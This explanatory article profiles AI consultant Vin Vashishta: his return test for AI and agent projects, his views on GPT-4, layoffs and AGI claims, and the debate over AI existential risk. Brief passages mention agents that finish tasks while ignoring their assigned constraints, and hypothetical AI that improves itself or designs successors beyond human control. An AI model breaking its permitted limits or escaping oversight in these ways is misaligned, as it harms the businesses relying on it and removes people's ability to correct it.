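# Vin Vashishta on claims that AGI is near and on AI existential risk

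## Who Vashishta is and how he judges AI

Vin Vashishta is an AI strategy consultant who advises companies on making money from data and AI. He founded the firm V Squared in 2012, wrote the book *From Data To Profit* and publishes the newsletter *High ROI AI* (ROI stands for return on investment). In his work, he asks what a company gets back for the money it spends on AI. This question is narrower than much of the public argument about AI, which is about how soon machines will match people and whether that would be dangerous.

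His career largely explains why he asks that question. Vashishta recounts in *From Data To Profit* (2023) that he began working in technology in 1996, on databases, websites and PC installation. He became interested in strategy while watching his employer go from industry leader to insolvency in two years. He was laid off twice during a decade in corporate jobs, and he concluded that no company would keep him for long if he produced technology without producing value. After the second layoff, in 2012, he started V Squared to build data science products, because nobody would hire him to do that work as an employee.

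The firm began with technical problems too. In Firebolt's *Vin Vashishta explains why we should stop using dashboards*, an undated interview from after the book's release, he says his early projects worked but he struggled to keep up momentum, because bigger projects needed bigger budgets and somebody had to justify them. So he moved towards strategy. Infinite Curiosity Pod's *Vin Vashishta on injecting reality into machine learning products* lists Walmart, JPMorgan Chase, Siemens and Airbus among his clients. Wiley published the book in July 2023, and Supply Chain Now's short biography, *Vin Vashishta*, describes it as a playbook for "monetizing data and AI". Most of his writing goes into the newsletter. *High ROI AI*, its entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, showed 721 issues by June 2026.

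### Some terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed definition or test. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions as varied as human-level intelligence, AI that handles only the economically useful kinds of thinking, and a new superintelligent form of life. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, describes it as "human-or-better intelligence", which also includes *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

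*Scaling* means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which doesn't include even severe layoffs.

A *doomer* is someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. The word is often pejorative, and people also use it more loosely. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, for example, was talking about jobs when he said in March 2026 that he was not "that big of a doomer" (reported in Fortune, 2026). An *accelerationist* thinks AI should be developed faster and with few restraints. Plenty of people are neither, since "doomer" describes a forecast and "accelerationist" a policy preference.

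### The return test

Vashishta's basic test for an AI project is whether it produces a return for the business that pays for it. In the Firebolt interview, he asked why anyone would start an initiative without knowing what it would return. He said that if a near-stranger on the street asks you for five dollars, you ask what it is for, and a data team should treat requests from its own company the same way.

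He applies this to his own field's products. He told the same interviewers that he had never seen a dashboard (a screen of business charts) with a positive return. He reasoned that a simple query and a display aren't worth the cost of a specialist data team, and that ordinary staff can learn to build dashboards themselves. In his view, any return comes from the models behind the dashboard, which can find patterns that people have missed. This is a sweeping claim based on one consultant's experience, and he gave no figures for it.

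By 2026 he was applying the test to *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. In an August 2026 interview on the podcast Supply Chain Now, he said that some companies keep a workflow as it is and only replace its existing technology with an agent. They see no return, he said, because the agent adds too little value. He thinks the return comes from redesigning the workflow around what the agent makes possible, as other companies do.

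Vashishta wants a company to plan the changed workflow first, then estimate how much value the change would create, set a budget from that estimate, and only then pick a technical solution that fits the budget. He also insists on counting recurring costs, because the company pays for computing every time an agent serves a request, in a way that it doesn't with ordinary software.

He gives no formula, but the reasoning fits on one line. Let *v* be the extra value of handling one request the new way, *c* the recurring cost of that request, *n* the number of requests over the period that the company cares about, and *F* the cost of building the system. The project pays if

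*n* × (*v* − *c*) > *F*.

If *c* is larger than *v*, extra volume increases the loss. Vashishta wants *c* to be "much, much lower" than the return on each request, which leaves room for errors in the estimates.

The podcast's host, Scott Luton, cited a McKinsey survey in which 5% of companies were under their AI budgets, 39% were over by up to 10%, 46% were over by 10% to 30%, and 8% were over by more than that. Vashishta said a company that never estimated the return can't know whether it should have spent 150% of its budget or 400%, and he didn't treat the overruns as the main problem. By the same logic, the 5% that stayed under budget may have spent their money on something worthless.

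This is a reasonable test for a company deciding what to buy, but it is a limited measure of AI. The result also depends on the old process, so a very capable agent can fail if that process was already cheap, and a crude model can pass if it was awful. The equation also leaves out costs to people outside the company, unless the company ends up paying them. So a string of failed corporate projects is weak evidence about how close AGI is and almost no evidence about whether AGI would be safe.

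### Sorting a workflow task by task

In a newsletter issue of about 25 May 2026, which Reletter lists with its opening lines, Vashishta described an exercise he runs before starting an agent project with a client. They map a real workflow task by task, then decide which tasks an agent can handle, which it can't, and which it shouldn't.

A better model or better data may let an agent do a task it can't manage today. But tasks an agent shouldn't do stay with a person because somebody has to answer for the decision, and a better model doesn't obviously change that.

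Vashishta's remarks on Supply Chain Now show why he doesn't judge an agent only by whether it finishes a task. People get fired, he said, for doing things the wrong way, not for being wrong. Luton cited research, which Vashishta had shared on LinkedIn, in which agents completed 99.2% of their tasks but followed the constraints on those tasks only 38.8% of the time. Luton didn't say which agents or tasks the researchers used, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of its size. Vashishta's remedy is what he calls an *intent contract*, which records whether the agent was supposed to serve the request, whether it followed the prescribed steps, whether it used only permitted tools, and what information it based each decision on. A company can use that record to work out what went wrong and defend what it did.

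The following example, which illustrates the exercise, is invented, as are its figures, and is not one of Vashishta's cases. An online shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month through a process with ten tasks.

| Task | Agent? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the request and find the order | Can | Text and a database lookup |
| 2. Pull the payment and delivery records | Can | The records are in the shop's systems |
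| 3. Check the request against the refund policy | Can | The policy is in writing |
| 4. Ask the customer for missing details | Can | Routine correspondence |
| 5. Inspect the returned item | Can't | The item is on a warehouse shelf |
| 6. Settle a conflict between courier and customer | Can't | One clerk knows which depots mis-scan parcels, and nobody has written it down |
| 7. Approve a refund of up to $100 within policy | Can | Clear rule, small loss if wrong |
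| 8. Approve a larger refund or an exception | Shouldn't | A manager answers for the money |
| 9. Refuse a refund on suspicion of fraud | Shouldn't | The shop is accusing a customer |
| 10. Pay, record the refund and notify the customer | Can | Follows from an approved decision |

The agent can manage six tasks out of ten, but suppose the shop changes nothing else, so a clerk still opens every request. A request used to take 20 minutes of staff time, worth $10. The agent saves four of those minutes, worth $2, and costs $1.50 to run, so the shop gains 50 cents a request, or $500 a month. If the system cost $30,000 to build, it will take five years to pay for itself.

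Now suppose the shop first redesigns the process so that undisputed claims of up to $100, which make up 700 of the 1,000 requests, need no inspection. The agent handles these from start to finish, which saves $7,000 a month in staff time. Running the agent on all 1,000 requests costs $1,500, and skipping inspections lets through another $1,500 of bad claims. That leaves $4,000 a month, even without counting any savings on the other 300 requests, so a $40,000 system pays for itself in ten months. Almost all of the difference between the two versions comes from the decision about inspections, since the agent is the same in both.

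A shop that wants its money back within a year can spend up to $48,000 on the redesigned process or $6,000 on the unchanged one. Vashishta says companies skip this calculation. In practice, the hard part is estimating what bad claims will cost. If skipping inspections cost $5,500 a month instead of $1,500, the whole gain would disappear, and the shop can't know the figure until it tries.

### What he says about layoffs

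In the illustration, those 700 requests used to take about 233 hours of staff time a month, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. That leaves the awkward question of what happens to the clerks.

Vashishta addressed the wider version of this around 21 May 2026, in an issue titled "Cloudflare And Meta Just Told You Which Jobs Get Cut Next". The internet security company Cloudflare had just cut 20% of its workforce while reporting record revenue growth, and Meta had cut 10%. In the opening of his argument, which appears in Reletter's listing, he wrote that the layoffs fit the early stages of what AI and agents are doing inside businesses, but that too many people focus on agents replacing people, and "that is not what is happening".

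In those opening lines he only denies the claim, but his other remarks from 2026 suggest what he believes instead. Four days later he published the issue with the task-mapping exercise and claimed in its headline that agents are first replacing the work that used to earn people promotions. On that account, agents take over tasks, and companies then rearrange jobs around what is left. In August he said on Supply Chain Now that experts silently make up for bad data every day, so companies see a workflow running smoothly, assume their systems are ready for agents, and then find out how much the people were doing. If he is right about that, companies that replace people with agents one for one will often regret it.

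The evidence from Cloudflare partly fits his view. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's engineering staff grew from 1,308 to 1,894, or by about 45%, while its total workforce shrank by a fifth. That looks like a change in its mix of work. But its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in comments that Fortune (2026) reported in May that the vast majority of those laid off were "measurers", a group in which he included middle management, finance, legal and internal auditing. He has also said that AI is eliminating this group. It makes little difference to a laid-off auditor whether the job was lost to an agent or to a reorganisation that agents made possible.

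Oxford Economics also rejects the replacement story, but for a different reason. In a client note that Fortune cited in March, it saw little sign of firms replacing staff with AI in large numbers, and accused them of "AI washing", or blaming the technology for their job cuts. Vashishta treats the layoffs as a real effect of AI but objects to the usual explanation of how AI causes them. The Oxford note came out before the May cuts at Cloudflare and Meta, so it can't establish what caused them.

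### What he sells

Vashishta has a direct financial interest in how companies think about AI. He sells consulting through V Squared and paid subscriptions to his newsletter. In 2019 he started an education business, High ROI Data Science. Its *Courses & Certifications* page lists eight courses in 2026, priced from $175 to $595, including certifications in AI strategy and product management. He earns more when companies adopt AI, and still more when they feel they need guidance to do it well.

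In the Firebolt interview, he spoke openly about how he wins over senior executives. He starts with the size of the opportunity. If that fails, he turns to "a little bit of fear", reminding a chief executive who has made big claims about AI that investors now want to see cash. He also told companies to train their own people for strategy roles instead of paying him by the hour for over a year. This advice counts somewhat in his favour, though he also sells training for those roles.

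On Supply Chain Now, he said that clients should make consultants support every step of their advice with evidence, including causal factors, risks and a plan for when things go wrong. His own marketing doesn't always meet that standard. The shop page credits him with generating over $4 billion in business value for clients, without showing how he calculated the figure. On the sales page for his strategy certification, High ROI Data Science cites a 2021 Accenture survey in which businesses with a holistic technical strategy saw 50% more growth than their peers. Such a survey can't show whether the strategy caused the growth or whether fast-growing companies can better afford strategists.

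## Claims that AGI is near, scaling limits and marketing

Vashishta seems to have said little or nothing in public about when AGI will arrive, or about the best-known claims that it is near. The term doesn't come up in SuperDataScience's *Harnessing GPT-4 for your Commercial Advantage* (2023), an hour-long podcast interview he recorded days after OpenAI released GPT-4, or in the openings of the five newsletter issues that Reletter listed in June 2026, which are about apps, agents, layoffs and computing costs. But he has made narrower claims about *large language models*, the text-predicting models behind current chatbots and agents, and some are specific enough to check.

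### What the labs claimed

The claims about AGI come mostly from the heads of *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, treated this as the latest of several ways Altman had suggested that AGI was close. Altman also wrote that month that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce (Fortune, 2025).

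Later that January, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman denied it and complained that the hype was "out of control again", according to Fortune (2025). In February he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Fortune (2025) also cited a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, that AGI could come as early as 2026.

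By August Altman had backed away from the term. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he also admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release of GPT-5 and talked to reporters about smart people getting overexcited in bubbles. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that he later suggested AGI might already have arrived with surprisingly little effect on society. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived.

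It's hard to say which of these statements are wrong, because AGI has no agreed definition. That is a good reason not to announce AGI at all, but Vashishta isn't on record as making this objection. Altman's forecast about agents was more useful than his statements about AGI because it included a year and an effect that companies could look for.

### What Vashishta said about GPT-4

In 2021 Vashishta predicted that causal inference (working out what causes what, rather than what merely occurs together) would become important, according to the summary of the SuperDataScience episode *Monetizing Machine Learning*. The episode was about making money from machine learning, so it would be a stretch to read his prediction as an early doubt about language models, which learn from patterns in text.

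In 2023, the host Jon Krohn told Vashishta that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, up from the 10th for the previous model, and in the 99th percentile on a biology olympiad, up from the 31st. Vashishta asked whether this reflected on the test takers or the test makers. He said that GPT-4 wasn't ready to replace people en masse, and that "if it can take and ace your test, your test isn't very good".

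This makes sense for job interviews, which he and Krohn were discussing. An employer learns little from a screening question once a chatbot can answer it for the candidate. But it doesn't work as a way of judging AI, because if every test a model passes is a bad test, no result could show that models are becoming more capable. He needed other reasons to show that GPT-4 fell short of people, and he gave two.

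One was reliability. Ordinary software has *functional requirements*, which set out what it needs to do. Vashishta said that models also need *reliability requirements*, which set out how often they must get it right, and that these decide how much control a person can hand over. He described three levels of control:

- **Tooling:** the person works faster but stays in full control, as with a nail gun.
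- **Teaming:** the model takes over part of the workflow. A screen at a McDonald's drive-through might suggest the coffee that a customer usually orders, but the customer still decides.
- **Collaboration:** the model gets some autonomy as well. An app that chose and ordered lunch by itself would be an example, and Vashishta thought nobody would accept it, because models couldn't predict people well enough.

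Vashishta cited Tesla's figures for crashes with and without its Autopilot system as a good example of comparing a machine's reliability with that of people, rather than with perfection.

In January, Fortune (2025) made a similar point, that few business uses can tolerate the 10% to 25% of inaccurate output that many language models produced. A simple calculation, which isn't Vashishta's, shows why this matters so much for agents. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step, it completes ten steps correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99% per step. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but a small gain in reliability can still make a useless agent useful.

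His other reason was that GPT-4 struggled to apply knowledge to new situations. He said this was why it did badly on the hardest programming exercises, where it was far more likely to make something up than to find the right answer. This is as close as he comes to arguing that language models lack something they need. But he was describing one model, and he expected people to hand over more work as GPT improved. The remark is out of date as a description of AI in general, since by late 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

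### His predictions and where he shifted

One of Vashishta's forecasts from that interview proved correct. Krohn asked how long it would be before such models could analyse tables as well as they analysed text, and Vashishta answered "Months, maybe less". About four months later, in July 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a tool that could analyse the spreadsheets they uploaded.

He also predicted that businesses would adopt the technology faster than any before it, and said that the next six months would be extremely interesting. He didn't say what he would count as adoption, so this prediction is harder to check. He forecast that people wouldn't turn leadership, strategy, product management or high-stakes decisions about money over to GPT "anytime soon", but gave no date.

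By November 2023 he was describing his brand as pragmatism. He told Kunal Jain, chief executive of the data science website Analytics Vidhya, that he had graduated during an AI hype cycle in the 1990s hoping to build advanced models at Microsoft, but had started out installing PCs (Sharma, *Mastering the Art of Data Science Strategy*, 2023). He still thought data science could live up to its own hype "because it works", and said he had seen the potential of models like GPT early, though he hadn't predicted ChatGPT's exact impact.

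He seems to have changed his mind about quick wins. In 2023 he said that a company could leapfrog its competitors by working out where GPT-4 fitted into its current application, because the model was so simple to deploy. In 2026 he said that companies that put an agent into an unchanged workflow see no return. These remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since the first was about customer products and the second about internal processes. He also said in 2023 that the larger, longer-term opportunities lay in new kinds of product. Still, his later advice is much less encouraging to a company that wants results in a few weeks.

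His view of autonomy changed less. In 2023 he said people wouldn't trust GPT with collaboration "for at least a little while". By 2026 he was helping clients choose which tasks to give to agents, which is roughly the development he had expected. He was still worried about reliability, as his proposal for intent contracts shows.

### Has scaling run out?

Vashishta isn't on record as arguing that scaling has reached its limits. In a newsletter issue of about 27 May 2026, he wrote that three changes to a company's AI strategy could save it 80% to 90% of its budget for *tokens*, the small pieces of text that labs charge for, according to Reletter. If that's true, many companies waste most of what they spend on AI, but it doesn't follow that larger models have stopped improving. His 2023 list of work that people would keep will hold for longer if progress is slowing down.

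One way to measure progress is *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is its average penalty for failing to expect the token that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 every time, its loss (using natural logarithms) is about 2.08. If that probability rises to 1/4, the loss drops to 1.39.

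Researchers have found that loss falls with computing power *C* roughly as

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ,

where *L*₀ is the part that no model can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.05 and the removable part of the loss starts at 1.00. Ten times the computing power brings it down to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79, and a thousand times to 0.71. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and gains slightly less, so scaling has diminishing returns even when it works exactly as expected. Someone who says that scaling has hit a wall needs to show something worse than this.

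Loss is also a limited measure of progress. A lower loss doesn't show whether a model can handle refunds according to a shop's rules, which is a very different task from predicting text.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is closer to what Vashishta cares about, because it measures finished work. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and records how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When it was published, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

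That score is more than a year old, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so it's hard to argue that AI has stopped improving at real work. But even if an agent rarely fails, somebody has to check every project unless the client can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong, and that is still what Vashishta calls teaming.

As of late 2026, Altman's forecast about agents looks more premature than foolish. The 2025 score also provides a rough check on it, since an agent that could match a professional on only one project in forty was unlikely to transform many companies that year. Fortune reported that researchers at an Agentic AI Summit that summer had warned that the technology had a long way to go.

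Being able to complete freelance projects is also far short of AGI. A freelancer gets a brief and hands over a file, while many jobs have no clear brief and never finish. In July 2026 the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) called the nature of this gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He described attempts to measure it, including a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Vashishta's observation that experts silently make up for bad data is about the same gap. If he is right, an agent could do well on tidy projects and still fail in an office where nobody has written down how the work gets done.

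### Commercial motives

Fortune reported in March 2025 that many researchers see lab leaders' predictions about AGI as marketing spin. The suspicion is reasonable, because labs need a lot of money and a company on the verge of AGI is more attractive to investors. Vashishta isn't on record as making this accusation. In the GPT-4 interview he did cite revenue to explain a lab's behaviour, but he was explaining why it had held a product back.

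Krohn suggested that Google delayed its chatbot, Bard, because it feared a backlash. Vashishta disagreed: "It wasn't the backlash, it was the monetization". He said Google earns money from search advertising, and a chatbot that gives one complete answer takes up advertising space and gives the user no reason to click on anything else. That's plausible, but he offered no evidence from inside Google, and the company could have worried about both.

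This kind of reasoning helps even less with Altman. He said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and two weeks later he told fans to lower their expectations. A commercial motive could explain both statements, since a seller may want to promote a product and also avoid disappointing customers. But if the same motive can explain anything Altman says, it can't show which of his statements are true. A possible commercial motive is a reason to check his claims against evidence such as the Remote Labor Index, but it doesn't make them false.

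Vashishta also had a product to sell in 2023, when Krohn introduced him to SuperDataScience listeners as the creator of a four-hour course called *GPT Monetization Strategy*. Vashishta told them that companies had to move fast because a two-person start-up could disrupt a whole industry. He imagined a firm reporting $130 million from a product released in June and said that numbers like this would start the rush, but he named no company that had earned close to that much. But he also warned that start-ups that only put a front end on GPT-4 would have no advantage they could defend, since anyone could do the same.

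Vashishta predicted that strategy and product management would be among the work that stays with people, and he sells certifications in both. He may well be right, but anyone who discounts Altman's predictions because OpenAI sells AI should discount this one too.

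## The dispute between doomers and accelerationists

Vashishta doesn't appear to have taken a side in this dispute. He has no known public position on human extinction, pausing AI development, laws to restrain it, or accelerationism. He writes a lot in his newsletter and on LinkedIn, so he may well have mentioned the subject in passing, but it doesn't seem to be a theme of his work.

Vashishta hasn't said that both camps are wrong, that he favours one of them, or that companies can ignore the whole question. The last view comes closest to how he works, since a client can follow his advice on agents without having any opinion about extinction. But the same is true of most business advice, so it doesn't show that he holds that view.

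In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that week, as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Some put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and others far higher. Researchers use *p(doom)* to mean a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine this probability.

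### The OpenAI boardroom fight

Vashishta had a good opportunity to join the argument in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Prospect described the firing as an apparent clash between doomers and accelerationists, because several board members believed that AI could destroy humanity.

Vashishta discussed the firing on Supply Chain Now on 20 November, a few days after it happened. He called it a "head scratcher" and said outsiders didn't know the board's reasons, because the board had said only that communication with Altman had broken down. He expected unhappy staff to leave for Microsoft, which had just announced it was hiring Altman, or for rivals such as Anthropic and Google. "The bigger theme is stability", he said. He thought the turmoil would put large businesses off OpenAI as a partner, and pointed out that they could run the same GPT models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud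 service.

Altman returned to OpenAI within days and never took the Microsoft job, but the advice was still sensible. Depending on one supplier is a problem whether the supplier's board fears extinction or just can't work with its chief executive. For the same reason, Vashishta's answer reveals very little about his views on AI risk. He was giving supply chain managers a quick reaction on a live show, and they didn't need to know whether the board was right to be afraid.

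### The danger he does warn about

In April 2024 Vashishta returned to Supply Chain Now to talk about "AI washing", which here meant exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what it can do. Luton mentioned a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that companies doing this could be breaking securities law. Vashishta talked about layoffs rather than regulation.

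His example was Devin, a product that its makers presented as an AI software engineer. By his account, a demonstration appeared to show Devin completing web development projects for people on social media, until a researcher looked into it and found that it wasn't that capable. He said the "biggest danger" was that executives would believe such demonstrations. His argument goes roughly like this:

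1. Sellers exaggerate what AI can do and hide how unreliable it is.
2. Executives find this hard to check, because a product that always gives an answer may not give the right one.
3. Some of them therefore lay off people whom the product can't replace.
4. The damage becomes visible only six months to a year later, when projects struggle and customers complain.

He concludes that exaggerated claims can lead to job losses and make a company's work worse before its leaders realise their mistake. This is plausible, but it has no bearing on the odds of extinction. Someone could accept his whole argument with a p(doom) of zero or 50%. Vashishta didn't say that these harms deserve attention before catastrophe does, and even that claim would leave the probability of catastrophe open.

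Some of his other remarks could be mistaken for views on extinction if quoted alone. In an undated Supply Chain Now episode, apparently from 2024, he said that however advanced the technology gets, people are "still here" and "it's not like we're disappearing". He was explaining how agents and people would handle customers' requests together, and meant that people would still be part of the work.

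He also said in November 2023 that "eventually we really will have AI" but that this was "still sort of far off in the distance". That sounds like a forecast about the technology, but he may have meant companies' own progress towards using AI, since he was telling them that they couldn't skip the work of collecting good data. He gave no date and didn't mention any danger.

In the 2024 episode he said that hype about generative AI was one to three years ahead of what it could do. He compared the agents of the time to a five-year-old you give a task but don't fully trust, and expected agents at the level of an intern within a couple of years. His view that the hype was premature gives little reason to dismiss warnings of catastrophe, which could still prove correct a few years later.

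### Keeping people in charge

Vashishta came closest to stating a principle about controlling AI in another remark from November 2023: "AI shouldn't lead people and we won't let it do that." He added that AI couldn't handle complex, high-stakes decisions but could support the people making them.

This combines a value judgement, a forecast and a claim about what AI could do at the time. The last may stop being true as models improve. The forecast is more interesting because it depends on people refusing to give a machine control even when it seems capable enough.

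His own account of business in August 2026 gives a reason to doubt that they will. He told Supply Chain Now that boards were pushing leadership teams to stop concentrating on managing risk and become "opportunistic", because investors now reward companies whose growth is speeding up. He was talking about the growth of ordinary companies, not accelerationism, and he said that the opportunistic ones were more likely to plan their workflows in detail. But "we won't let it" depends on somebody enforcing it, and a manager under pressure to grow faster has an incentive to give an agent decisions that a person used to make.

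Vashishta's answer for a company is the intent contract. He said a company is responsible for what its agent does and should be able to show that a person in charge would have done nothing differently. This is a sensible standard for a supply chain, where someone can usually find and fix a mistake.

The same method would help much less against the dangers that doomers have in mind. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI helps build stronger versions of itself before people can understand them. If the AI's goals differed from ours, people might not be able to contain it, and then they couldn't act on what an audit trail showed.

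Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, rather than a rogue AI. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. An intent contract could help a company refuse a customer's dangerous request. But someone who runs their own agent also writes its contract, so the agent could help them build a weapon without violating it. This is a limit of intent contracts rather than a mistake in Vashishta's advice, since he has never offered them as a solution to this problem.

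### Costs and benefits outside the company

A doomer could also object to Vashishta's return test, because a risk can be too large for any one company to bear and so be missing from every company's accounts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab worth $1 trillion expects to earn $10 billion from a new model. Training the model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1,000 trillion, so the world's expected loss is $100 billion. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, far less than it expects to earn. Every other lab can do the same calculation and get a similar answer. Extinction would be even harder to account for, since it has no sensible price.

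An accelerationist could reply that the lab's accounts also leave out most of the benefits. If the model speeds up medical research and makes goods cheaper, patients and customers might gain $200 billion that the lab never collects. The world would then gain on average, even after subtracting the $100 billion. Restraint would deny those benefits to people alive now, and someone who dies waiting for a treatment would lose them permanently.

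So the return test can't show which camp is right. Even a reliable p(doom) wouldn't be enough to show whether a pause is a good idea, because a pause only helps if it makes catastrophe less likely. Let *r* be the amount by which a delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, *D* the harm that a catastrophe would do, *b* the benefits lost per month of waiting and *t* the length of the delay in months. On this simple account, the delay is worth it if

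*r* × *D* > *b* × *t*.

If p(doom) is tiny, *r* must be tiny too, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. But *r* can also be close to zero when p(doom) is high, for example if the lab learns nothing useful during the delay or a rival builds the same model in the meantime. Two people can therefore agree on p(doom) and still disagree about whether to pause.

The problem of rivals is a reason to involve governments. In July 2026, staff at several competing labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause. The signers are hard to place in either camp, which is another reason not to infer Vashishta's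 camp from something he left unsaid.

### Are the warnings marketing?

When Vashishta complains about hype, he is talking about exaggerated benefits. In August 2026, for example, he accused other strategists of hiding behind the AI label and telling clients that anyone who doesn't invest is a dinosaur, instead of proving that the investment will pay. He isn't on record as sharing some critics' view that AI companies warn about catastrophe because it helps them sell.

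The computer scientist Cal Newport does make the charge in *Dear AI Companies*, and calls the practice "doom trolling". In a passage quoted by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026), he argues that companies that really believed in these risks would be morally obliged to act on them and to help force other companies to do the same. If they don't, he suggests, they may be trying to make their technology look powerful before selling shares to the public, or to attract engineers from a culture steeped in doomerism. The venture capitalist David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a different scheme, *regulatory capture*, in which a company uses fear to obtain rules that hold back smaller competitors.

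Newport gives two options but leaves out a third. A lab's leaders might believe the danger is real but think a rival would build the same system if they stopped. That belief is convenient for them, but they could hold it sincerely.

Frightening the public is also an odd way to advertise. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem. He denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. Still, Newport's explanation is about investors and engineers, who may react to the same warnings very differently.

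The July statement is harder to explain as advertising, because it came from staff at rival labs and didn't promote any one of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that such agreement was striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries. The signers were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Sacks's charge could still apply, since established labs might all gain from rules that kept newcomers out. But the signers asked for tools for pacing AI development, which could also slow their own employers, and they would have little reason to ask for that if they only wanted to sell more AI.
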